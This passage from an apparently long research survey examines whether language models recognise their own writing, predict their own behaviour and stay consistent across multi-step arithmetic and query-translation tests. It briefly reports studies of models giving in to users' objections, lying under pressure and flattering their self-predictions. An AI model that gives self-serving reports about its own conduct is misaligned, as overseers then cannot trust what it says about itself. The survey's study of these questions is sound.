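That remark shows a flaw in the list test. To pass it, a model has to identify itself by name, but many models are trained on text written before they existed. GPT-5 could therefore recognize a text as its own and still choose another name. The yes-or-no test doesn't have this flaw, but the models did badly on it too.

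Other researchers had reported that models recognize their own text well. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the format of the test. The study tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models tended to do better when they picked their own text from a pair than when they judged one text alone. They also did better when the texts appeared in the user's message than as the model's own earlier turns, which is surprising if models have a sense of what they would say.

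Models also tend to identify the better text as their own. St. Amand and colleagues compared each model's accuracy at recognizing its own text with the gap between its rating and the other writer's on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Models were nearly always right when the other writer was much weaker, and did worse than chance when it was stronger. The researchers also asked the models which of two texts was better, using almost the same prompts. Depending on the kind of text, the models' preference for their own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognized it.

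This could explain much of GPT-4's success in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Three of its four wrong options came from far weaker models (ada-001, babbage-001 and curie-001), so GPT-4 could have scored well by choosing the best reply. That strategy would not help ada-001, the weakest model in the group.

However, models probably do recognize their own writing to some extent, even after accounting for quality. In the two-text format with texts in the user's message, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would recognize its own text against a writer with the same rating. The estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and for 17 of those the whole margin of error was above 50%. When they kept only pairs of models with nearly equal ratings, they had too little data to confirm this.

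They also fine-tuned three models (trained them further on new examples) to recognize their own text. The skill carried over to formats the models hadn't practised. But recognizing a text was still hard to separate from liking it, because the models also came to prefer their own text when asked only about quality. When they compared two texts, this preference rose by a median of 25 percentage points.

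### Predicting an answer that isn't on the page

A tester can avoid testing recognition by making the model produce its prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked for a property of the answer, to catch models that just answer the inner question. In one example, the model completes "Early in 1931, the ..." with "Kingdom of Nejd". When asked hypothetically for the second character of its output, it should answer "i". A model that ignores the hypothetical wording will say "Kingdom" and fail.

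For other questions, the models had to predict whether their answer would be odd or even, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They had to reply without a chain of thought. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer for that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on the same properties with new datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

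Training could have taught the model general patterns in its behaviour that another model could learn from the same data. To test this, Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, the two should predict that behaviour about equally well. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

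The trained models also became better at predicting how often their answers would have a given property, even though their training examples included only the most likely answer and no percentages. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. Llama's predictions of such percentages were off by 23.0 points on average before training and 8.7 after. A model trained on another model's behaviour was still off by 21.3.

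After training GPT-4o to predict its own answers, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, none of which asked the model to predict what it would say. On other prompts where this changed its answers, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its earlier answers.

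The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 76.5% of the time.

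### Self-knowledge or a good guess about similar models

Suppose nearly every model names *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as the best film of 2022. A model can then correctly predict that it will give the same answer, but so can anyone who knows what models usually say. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't. It is hard to decide which outside observer to compare the model with.

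Binder and colleagues chose pairs of models that behaved differently. This makes self-prediction easy to distinguish from general knowledge, but it puts the second model at a disadvantage in predicting the first, because its own behavior is a poor guide to the first model's. A near-copy of Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama does. If so, Llama's advantage would come from resemblance, and self-prediction would be the extreme case of predicting a similar model.

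In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in the random seed used for training. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, then asked it which was the better English sentence. The probabilities show the model's actual preference, so the researchers could check its answers against them.

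They did the same with single words, asking which of two words better continued a text. This is much like the quilt test, except that there are two options instead of five and the tester can read the preference directly from the probabilities. Some of the texts were real. Others were nonsense or random words, which have no right answer that all the models might know.

The models did well on grammar whether they were tested by their probabilities or by direct questions, but the two methods often disagreed about individual sentences. The correlation between a model's reports and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's reports matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After Song and colleagues accounted for this similarity, a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. This held for both grammar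 and word prediction, including when they looked only at the largest models.

The two studies are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, and found little ability to do so before training, while Song and colleagues didn't train theirs. A direct test would repeat Binder's training with a second model that differs from the first only in its random seed. Neither study includes this test, but the experiment in which GPT-4o learned from Claude's answers is similar. The old and new versions of GPT-4o were nearly the same model, yet the new version's predictions fit its own answers better than they fit the old version's. Resemblance alone doesn't easily explain this, although the comparison covers only prompts on which the two versions disagreed.

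Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), offers an interpretation that fits both sets of results. He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but he doesn't think this shows explicit awareness of their own processing. A model could predict its answer by running the same computation that normally produces it.

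Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, refine this distinction. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a representation about the model's own internal state. A model that only runs its usual computation meets just the first condition. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number became too large, and its reports might be reliable, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

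Singh and colleagues also found that some apparent evidence of privileged access can come from the input. In an earlier experiment, models predicted labels computed from their own internal activity. The researchers trained simple classifiers on only the input text's initial encoding, before the model had processed it, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When the researchers scrambled the original labels, so that the labels derived from them no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did barely better than always naming the more common label.

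This second condition matters for claims about awareness, but less for hypothetical consistency. If a model can reliably predict which film it would name, it may not matter whether it represents its own state or reruns the question internally, as long as the prediction is about that model in particular.

### Predicting behaviour across many prompts

The broadest test so far suggests that models usually can't predict their own behavior accurately, at least for questions about general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did in nine evaluations, covering topics including bias, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. It tested twelve model configurations from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

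For the test about giving up correct answers, the researchers measured how often a model gave them up in each school or professional subject, then asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the model's actual behaviour, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no relation. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation across all evaluations was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they also saw the exact test questions.

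When the same models saw the same questions and predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about *themselves* reached 0.35, though averaging gave it an advantage by removing noise. Comparing each model's predictions with every model's behaviour separately avoids that advantage. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the predictor's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so almost all the information in them applied to models in general.

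On the capability evaluations, models mostly did worse on the same subjects, so information specific to one model would have given it little advantage in predicting its own answers. But on the evaluations that tested whether models follow policies while using tools, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model. Predictions were weak there too, although a long interaction is hard to predict from its opening. Larger models weren't detectably better at predicting themselves, but the margin of error doesn't rule out a small improvement.

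The one consistent effect of the word "you" was that, on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Asking a model about itself gave a more flattering answer without improving accuracy.

Training helped only a little. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, much as Binder and colleagues had done. The models learned to predict the kinds of behaviour in the training data, but training also changed their behaviour, so a model could end up accurately describing how it behaved before training. Pres and colleagues want to train models until their descriptions match their behaviour, and this experiment shows that the behaviour may change during such training.

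Other recent results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both became much better at judging new true-or-false claims about their own behaviour after being trained on such claims. But each model, when trained on claims about the other, judged them as well as the other model did.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a positive result from comparing models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations by models from other families. The test measured how much each explanation helped a third model predict the behaviour. Self-explanations helped more in every family, even when the outside explainer was stronger. Access to their own reasoning may have helped reasoning models, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. Because the outside explainers came from other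 families, resemblance could again account for some of the difference.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training. In one task, a model has to name a particular word of its future reply, from the first to the tenth, without a chain of thought. Ten models scored between 38% and 60%. Across all the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (*p* = 0.021), though these other models weren't near-copies of the models they were predicting.

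Naphade and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and measured how often it chose each one after reasoning. Then they asked it to predict its eventual choice without reasoning. These predictions were closer to the final choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. This may be only because being asked to predict made the model less confident, since the measure they used, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the model chooses option A 30% of the time after reasoning, but gives it a probability of 99% when it answers immediately. The divergence is about 2.6. A prediction of 50% for each option, which requires no knowledge of the model's choices, would reduce it to about 0.08. Comparing the model's predictions with a constant 50–50 guess would help to test this explanation.

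The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from short answers to a single prompt. The advantage mostly disappears when models have to predict tendencies across many prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this may be because a model can compute its next word during the same pass in which it makes the prediction, whereas no single pass represents the rate at which it gives in to users. The explanation fits the pattern, but they present it as a possible reading and didn't test it directly.

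### From predicting an answer to using it

Binder and colleagues' results are the most clearly connected to multi-step reasoning. They suspect that a trained model simulates its own answer and then works out the requested property of that answer. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount ...", the model would first arrive at "Fuji", without writing it down, and then find the "u". The film question has the same structure.

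If models do simulate themselves in this way, they can use an unspoken answer as a step towards another. But Binder and colleagues offer self-simulation only as a possible mechanism. Their experiments measure just the final prediction, so a wrong prediction doesn't show which step failed. A model might arrive at "Fuji" and then get the second letter wrong, since it processes text as tokens rather than letters. A tester could check for this problem by asking for the second letter of "Fuji" in a separate prompt.

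That would turn the experiment into a test of compositional consistency. Binder and colleagues already describe success on their indirect questions as compositional consistency, but the term fits only loosely. They take the correct letter from the model's actual output, so they measure whether the model predicts its own output correctly, not whether its direct and decomposed answers agree.

There is little sign that models get better at predicting their own words as they improve at other things. In Naphade and colleagues' word task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 47.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.0% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 42.6%. Longer or more varied replies are harder to predict, which could hide an improvement. A low score on this task would be weak evidence that a model can't reason in steps.

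Reasoning models complicate the test because they can draft an answer in their chain of thought and then describe it. Binder and colleagues, like Naphade and colleagues, forbade this. In ordinary use there is no reason to forbid it, and a model that drafts an answer before predicting it may well be right, but its success would then show that it can report what it has already written. Blandfort and Pawar allowed brief reasoning, which improved two of the three frontier models' predictions about themselves when the models could see the test questions. However, their predictions about AI agents in general also improved.

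*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances, a problem it calls "hypothetical (in)consistency." As an easier practical solution, the paper proposes letting the model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply.

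## Tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on arithmetic and database queries

Chen and colleagues tested compositional consistency on GPT-3 models and GPT-4 between August 2022 and June 2023, as they had for hypothetical consistency. They chose nested arithmetic and translating questions about US geography into a database query language, because every step in these tasks has a right answer. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Even the best models were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on the geography questions. These rates are hard to interpret, because a model that makes ordinary mistakes will also contradict itself often.

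### Nested arithmetic

For the arithmetic task, Chen and colleagues generated 400 random expressions. Each used whole numbers from 1 to 999 and the operations +, −, × and /, all picked with equal probability. Expressions could be nested up to five levels deep, with brackets around each inner expression.

Their own example, (2×3)+(6/2), is a small one. The test goes as follows:

1. Ask the model for 2×3, for 6/2 and for the whole expression, in three separate prompts, and store the answers. Suppose they are 6, 3 and 9.
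2. Put one stored sub-answer back into the whole expression. This gives two new prompts, 6+(6/2) and (2×3)+3.
3. Ask the model for both, and compare each reply with the stored answer to the whole expression.

A case passes if the sub-answer is right and the two final answers are the same. Each prompt began with three to ten solved examples.

The test replaces only one step at a time. The prompt 6+(6/2) still contains a division, so the decomposed answer is the answer to a slightly shorter problem. In a long expression, the model must still compute nearly all of the steps after the substitution.

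The test items were also much harder than the example. Fewer than 1% of the numbers from 1 to 999 have a single digit, so a typical item would look more like (487×913)+(517/83). Most people would need paper to work that out, but the models had to answer without writing out any steps.

An expression with *n* operations contains *n* − 1 smaller expressions, each of which yields a test. An expression with three operations yields two tests and one with ten yields nine, so long expressions count for more if all the tests are pooled. Tests from the same expression also aren't independent, because they all compare a new reply with the same stored answer. If that answer is wrong, a test can pass only if the model repeats the mistake.

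Division causes a further problem. Dividing one random number from 1 to 999 by another gives a whole number only about 0.7% of the time, and 58% of expressions with three operations contain at least one division. Chen and colleagues don't say how they compared answers that aren't whole numbers, which could matter a lot. Suppose a model makes no mistakes but rounds every answer to two decimal places. It gives 6.23 for 517/83 and 5,606.02 for (517/83)×900. When 6.23 replaces 517/83 in the second expression, the model gives 5,607. The final answers disagree only because of rounding, but the case counts as a failure if the tester accepts 6.23 as correct.

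*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity in a later arithmetic test by telling the model to give decimals rounded to at most 15 significant digits. Such a rule would make the rounding errors tiny, but the tester would still have to decide how close two answers must be to count as the same.

### Translating questions into FunQL

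The other task used GeoQuery, a collection of 880 English questions about US geography, each paired with a translation into a formal query that a computer can run against a database. Chen and colleagues sampled 400 of the questions, with translations in a language called FunQL. One question is "Which state has the city with the most population?", and its translation is

`state(loc_1(largest_one(population_1(city(all)))))`

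The query is easiest to read from the inside out. It starts with all cities, looks up their populations, keeps the city with the largest population, finds the places that contain it, and keeps only the states.

The phrase "city with the most population", which is part of the question, translates to `largest_one(population_1(city(all)))`. The tester asks the model to translate it and the full question in separate prompts, after two to ten solved examples. A case passes if the model translates the phrase correctly and the same translation appears within its translation of the full question, even if the rest of that translation is wrong.

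Chen and colleagues call the resulting rate an upper bound on compositional consistency. In the arithmetic test, they put the sub-answer back into the question and asked again. They didn't do this on GeoQuery, probably because the new question would be half English and half FunQL. If the direct answer contains the right fragment, the model used that fragment, but it might not write the same query around it if the fragment were supplied. For example, a model could write `loc_2`, which finds things located *in* a place, where the query needs `loc_1`, and still pass because the fragment inside is correct. Given the fragment, it might write `loc_1` instead, and the two final answers would differ.

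The bound isn't strict, however, because FunQL can express some requests in more than one way. "The largest state" can be written as `largest(state(all))`, but a query that looks up every state's area and keeps the biggest would return the same state. A model that used one form for the phrase and the other in the whole question would fail a check for the exact fragment, even though the two forms mean the same thing. So the true rate could be higher than the measured one if models often switch between equivalent forms.

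### Results

Chen and colleagues say they tested six models, but the final version of their paper lists only five: ada-001, babbage-001, curie-001, davinci-003 and GPT-4. An earlier version includes davinci-001, which is presumably the sixth.

davinci-003 and GPT-4 were the most consistent. GPT-4 clearly beat davinci-003 on arithmetic, but had no such lead on GeoQuery. Extra solved examples helped on GeoQuery, especially for davinci-003.

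It makes sense that examples would help there, because the model has to learn FunQL from them. Someone who knew only English couldn't tell that `loc_1` and `loc_2` point in opposite directions. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) reports that its version of GeoQuery has 57 predicates, the basic terms from which queries are built. Two solved examples can show only a few of them, and ten will probably still leave some out. The paper also reports that a specialized system had reached 91.1% accuracy on GeoQuery by 2011. But the standard split of the data has 600 training questions, sixty times the largest number of examples in any of the language models' prompts.

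Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, measured how much accuracy depends on the notation a model writes in. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, ten solved examples and tested it on GeoQuery questions that needed longer programs than those in the examples. It got 31.0% right with FunQL. When they asked for Python instead and added a description of the available classes and functions, it got 80.7% right. JavaScript and Scala did about as well as Python, although Scala is much rarer in the text that models learn from.

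If a model can express the same question correctly in Python, its failure in FunQL doesn't show that it can't combine the steps. Bogin and colleagues measured accuracy rather than consistency, and they used a different model, so we can't tell from their result how many of the GeoQuery inconsistencies came from unfamiliar notation, though the number is probably not small.

### Two kinds of failure

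On arithmetic, 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues counted had a right sub-answer but differing final answers, and the other 10% had a wrong sub-answer but matching final answers. On GeoQuery, the corresponding shares were about 59% and 41%.

The GeoQuery question "What is the population of Texas?" could produce either kind of failure. In FunQL, the state is `stateid('texas')`. In the first kind, a model would translate "Texas" correctly on its own but write `state(texas)` in its query for the full question. In the second, it would write `state(texas)` both times.

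The counting rule would produce a figure like 90% whatever the model is like, so the figure doesn't show that models do arithmetic steps well but can't put them together. When the answers are long numbers, two wrong calculations rarely give the same result, so nearly all the cases with a wrong sub-answer are excluded as undefined. The remaining cases are mostly failures with a right sub-answer.

On GeoQuery, a wrong sub-answer is much more likely to count as consistent. The tester never asks a second full question, so the model only has to repeat its mistranslation, which models that misunderstand a piece of notation will tend to do.

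At least two in five of the GeoQuery failures were therefore repeated mistakes, which most people would call consistent. If a model had a consistency rate of 60% and 41% of its failures were of this kind, counting them as consistent would raise its rate to 76% without changing how often it was wrong.

### How often ordinary mistakes produce a contradiction

On arithmetic, the models' consistency rates rose almost linearly with their accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest this may explain why GPT-4 did so well on arithmetic but not on GeoQuery. Every model except davinci-001 was slightly more accurate than consistent.

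An invented example shows why the two might go together. Suppose a model gets 95% of the sub-answers right, 60% of the whole expressions and 70% of the expressions with a sub-answer put in. Its mistakes are independent of one another, and two wrong calculations never end in the same number. Then the cases divide up like this:

| Sub-answer | Whole expression | Expression with sub-answer put in | Share of cases | Result |
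|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 39.9% | pass |
| right | wrong | right | 26.6% | fail |
| right | right | wrong | 17.1% | fail |
| right | wrong | wrong | 11.4% | fail |
| wrong | either | either | 5.0% | undefined |

The model passes only if it gets all three answers right, which happens 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 39.9% of the time. Excluding the undefined cases from the denominator raises the rate to 39.9 out of 95, or 42%. Chen and colleagues don't make clear which denominator they used. The choice makes little difference here, but it would matter more for a model that gets many sub-answers wrong.

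A rate of about 40% is therefore what one would expect from a model that makes unrelated errors on hard sums, even if it has no special difficulty combining steps. In this example, every counted failure also has a correct sub-answer, compared with 90% in the real data.

Only the second row, about half of the failures, looks like trouble with the whole problem, because the model succeeds once someone has done a step for it. Even that isn't surprising, since an expression with one fewer operation is easier. In the third row, the model gets the whole expression right but fails the shorter one.

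The assumption that mistakes are independent is probably false, since some expressions are harder than others. This also changes the expected rate. Suppose that half of the expressions are easy, and the model gets everything about them right. On the hard half, it gets 90% of the sub-answers right, 20% of the whole expressions and 40% of the expressions with a sub-answer put in. The overall accuracies are the same as before: 95%, 60% and 70%. But the model now passes

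$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.90 \times 0.20 \times 0.40) = 0.536,$$

or 53.6% of all cases instead of 39.9%. That is a little below its 60% accuracy on whole expressions, which is the pattern in the data.

A mixture like this even produces a straight line. Suppose that models differ only in the share of expressions that are easy for them, and that all of them do equally badly on the hard ones. Write *w* for a model's accuracy on whole expressions and *c* for its share of passes. With the numbers above,

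$$1 - c = 1.16\,(1 - w).$$

Consistency falls by 1.16 percentage points for each point of accuracy lost. A model that is 60% accurate is 53.6% consistent, and one that is 80% accurate is 76.8% consistent. Real models won't fit this line exactly, but the example shows that accuracy and consistency can have a near-linear relation even if consistency is not a separate skill.

The consistency rate could move much further in either direction depending on how the model's mistakes overlap. With the same three accuracies, all three answers could be right in anywhere from 25% to 60% of cases. If the model also repeated its wrong answers whenever it could, up to 90% of cases would pass, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the consistency rate. A rate well below the one predicted from accuracy would indicate a problem that accuracy misses, while a rate well above it would mean that the model was making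 the same mistakes in both versions of the question.

To find out, a tester would have to compare each rate with a baseline. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar correction in a different kind of test, which checks whether models agree with their own output when they evaluate it. It rescales every score so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement is negligible in arithmetic with long numbers, so the baseline there should be the agreement expected given ordinary mistakes. A model that passes 50% of the time is slightly more consistent than expected if that baseline is 39.9%, and slightly less if it is 53.6%. Determining which baseline is right requires the model's answers to each expression, because average accuracies don't separate hard items from easy ones.

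Every failure with a right sub-answer still contains at least one wrong final answer, so the model did make a mistake. Chen and colleagues conclude that their results are another reason not to trust language models on complex multi-step tasks without extensive testing, which was good advice for the models of 2023. But the arithmetic results add little to what a plain accuracy score would have shown.

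### No rerun on current models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of either experiment on current models. OpenAI has retired the GPT-3 models, so the original experiments can't be repeated in full.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) cites the distinction between hypothetical and compositional consistency but tests models on other problems, such as comparing points on a line and reasoning about family trees. Even the reasoning models it tested sometimes contradicted themselves on these problems. The protocol in *Operadic consistency* (2026), which compares only the direct and decomposed answers, is closer to the GPT-3 and GPT-4 tests.

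A rerun on current models would have to prevent them from using a calculator or writing out their working, since either would change what the test measures. The arithmetic prompt in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* is a useful starting point because it rules out explanations, steps and outside tools, and allows only the answer in a fixed format. However, a reasoning model given this prompt may still work through steps that don't appear in the visible reply.

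Reporting results separately for each level of nesting would also help. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on artificial languages with nested structure. The networks handled longer inputs but not very deeply nested ones, which were rare in their training data. If the same is true of large models, a single average over all depths could combine near-perfect consistency on shallow expressions with almost none on the deepest.

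## Later tests of whether models can combine answers they know

A model that makes ordinary mistakes on hard sums will often give inconsistent answers, even if it has no special trouble combining steps. Later researchers mostly avoided this problem by using only questions whose steps the model can already answer. For example, a model that correctly answers who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne) and when Boyne was born (1971) has the facts it needs to answer when the book's author was born. The compositionality gap is the share of such questions that the model still gets wrong.

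The idea of testing whether models can combine answers they know dates from 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, credit it to Press and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models kept failing on whole questions even when they answered each step correctly.

### What the gap counts

In symbols, if a model gets both steps right on $B$ questions, and also gets the whole question right on $W$ of those, then

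$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{W}{B}.$$

The gap is calculated only from questions where the model gets both steps right. For example, if a model gets both steps right on 60 out of 100 questions, and answers the full question correctly on 36 of those 60, its gap is 24 out of 60, or 40%.

The table compares the gap with Chen and colleagues' compositional consistency, for a model that always names Boyne as the author.

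| Boyne's birth year | Birth year of the book's author | Compositional consistency | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 (right) | 1971 (right) | consistent | no failure |
| 1971 (right) | 1969 (wrong) | inconsistent | failure |
| 1969 (wrong) | 1969 (wrong) | consistent | left out |
| 1969 (wrong) | 1971 (right) | inconsistent | left out |

Measuring the gap requires an answer key, so it can't be done for a question like what the best movie of 2022 was. The gap covers only questions where the decomposed answer is correct, so a wrong direct answer always contradicts the decomposed one. The gap is therefore the rate at which direct and decomposed answers disagree on those questions.

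One drawback is that different models are scored on different questions. Suppose a small model knows both steps for 100 famous books and gets 50 of the two-step questions right. A larger model knows both steps for the same 100 books and for 100 obscure ones, and gets 70 of the two-step questions right for the famous books and 30 for the obscure ones. Both models have a gap of 50%, although the larger one is better on the famous books and can answer questions that the small one can't.

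### Eighteen two-step tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on 18 tasks. Some involve facts, such as going from a landmark to its country to that country's capital. Others involve words (find the opposite of "bogus", then translate it into Spanish), arithmetic (add 100, then double), or colours. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, given as input-output pairs with no explanation of the task, and the model had to produce exactly the right output.

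Some tasks can be done in either order. A model can turn 922 into 2044 by adding 100 and then doubling, or by doubling and then adding 200. Khandelwal and Pavlick counted such a question only if the model could do the steps of both routes.

Llama 3 (3B), a small open model, failed on 20% to 100% of the questions whose steps it could solve, depending on the task. Across the 18 tasks, its success rate on the steps was uncorrelated with its success rate on the whole questions.

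Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks.

| Comparison | Gap of the first | Gap of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B parameters | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini (reasoning) | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 41% | 31% |

Larger models did better, but the improvement levelled off, and the instruction-tuned 405B version of Llama 3 did no better than the 70B one. Each model answered 400 questions, 100 per task, and the gap is measured only on questions where the model got both steps right. If there were 300 such questions, a gap of around 40% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The difference between GPT-4o and o4-mini is clearly much larger than chance could produce, but the difference between the two DeepSeek models is not much larger.

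Chen and colleagues' experiments didn't allow written reasoning, so they don't show how reasoning models would do. With up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still had a gap, even though they could write down "John Boyne" before looking for a birth year. The limit may have cut some of R1's reasoning short. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reasoning, because o4-mini differs from GPT-4o in other ways. OpenAI hasn't published the details of either model, and both can also use external tools. o4-mini and R1 are well over a year old, so current reasoning models may have a smaller gap.

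The format of the prompts probably accounts for part of the gap. The rule "add 100" is easy to see from examples such as 922 → 1022, but "add 100, then double" is harder to infer from examples such as 922 → 2044. A model can therefore be able to do both steps and still fail the combined task because it didn't infer the rule. The same could happen with books, where a year next to a title looks more like a publication date than the author's year of birth.

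Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this by adding an instruction to each prompt, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." They left out OpenAI's models because their answers were harder to score. A clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size and with reasoning than it had without the instruction, and Llama 3 (70B) came much closer to closing it. Changing only the layout of the examples made no significant difference for Llama 3 (3B). So, at least for larger models, some of the published gap comes from trouble guessing the task.

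### Facts from memory and facts in the prompt

Tests from 2026 avoid that problem by using ordinary questions. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off. It used chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with 200 chains of each length. One example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" It scored a model on a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it, so the share of wrong answers is again the compositionality gap.

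On two-step questions, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got 37% to 64% right, a gap of 36% to 63%. With four or more steps, none of them got more than 12% right. That is a steeper fall than one would expect if every connection between facts were equally hard. A two-step question requires one connection and a four-step question requires three, so if each succeeded 64% of the time, the best model would get 0.64³, or 26%, of the four-step questions right.

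The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same kinds of facts. All three models got 100% of the two-step questions right and at least 94% of the three-step ones. On longer chains, though, Kimi's score fell from 81% at four steps to 29% at six, while DeepSeek's fell to chance by five steps and Nemotron's by six.

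The 2023 finding that models often fail to combine steps in a direct answer therefore still holds for these open models when they have to recall the facts. When the prompt includes the facts, the finding holds only for longer chains. Detkov and colleagues didn't test closed models, some of which are stronger, and they turned off reasoning, a mode that developers may not have optimized.

Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always help, though. In another test, Detkov and colleagues described a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connected pairs, such as "AB-CD", and asked the model to name any point exactly two connections away from a given one. The same three models named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9% to 40%. With an average of three connections per point, about 14% of random guesses would be right, so the weakest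 model did no better than guessing.

This task is harder than following a chain of facts because a point usually has several neighbours, and the model has to rule out points that are also directly connected to the start.

Smaller models fail on much easier problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives the birth years of three people, then introduces three more, each of whom shares a birth year with someone in the first group. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and none of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens reliably did better. Different wordings and answer formats didn't help. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron probably do so much better on two-step chains because they are larger and were trained on far more text, but the two tests also differ in other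 ways.

### Memorised answers and invented facts

Unfamiliar prompts make the gap look larger than it is, but memorised answers have the opposite effect. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" by combining her birth year, 1984, with the fact that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. It might also give that answer because her name often appeared near "United States" in its training data, or because it guessed a country that is often the answer.

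Yang and colleagues dealt with this by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Detkov and colleagues used a weaker filter, which removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities. But two entities can appear together on many web pages without being linked in Wikidata, so some of the correct answers from memory may still come from shortcuts. If so, the true gap is larger than 36% to 63%.

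A more reliable solution is to teach the model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that did this by fine-tuning models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Suppose a researcher invents a person, her home town, and the town's mayor. No website connects the person with the mayor, so a model that names him in a direct answer must have combined the two facts.

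Without writing out a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. They did well on questions about the invented facts when they could write a chain of thought, so they had learned the facts and could use them together. A single average gap would hide this difference between the two kinds of pairs.

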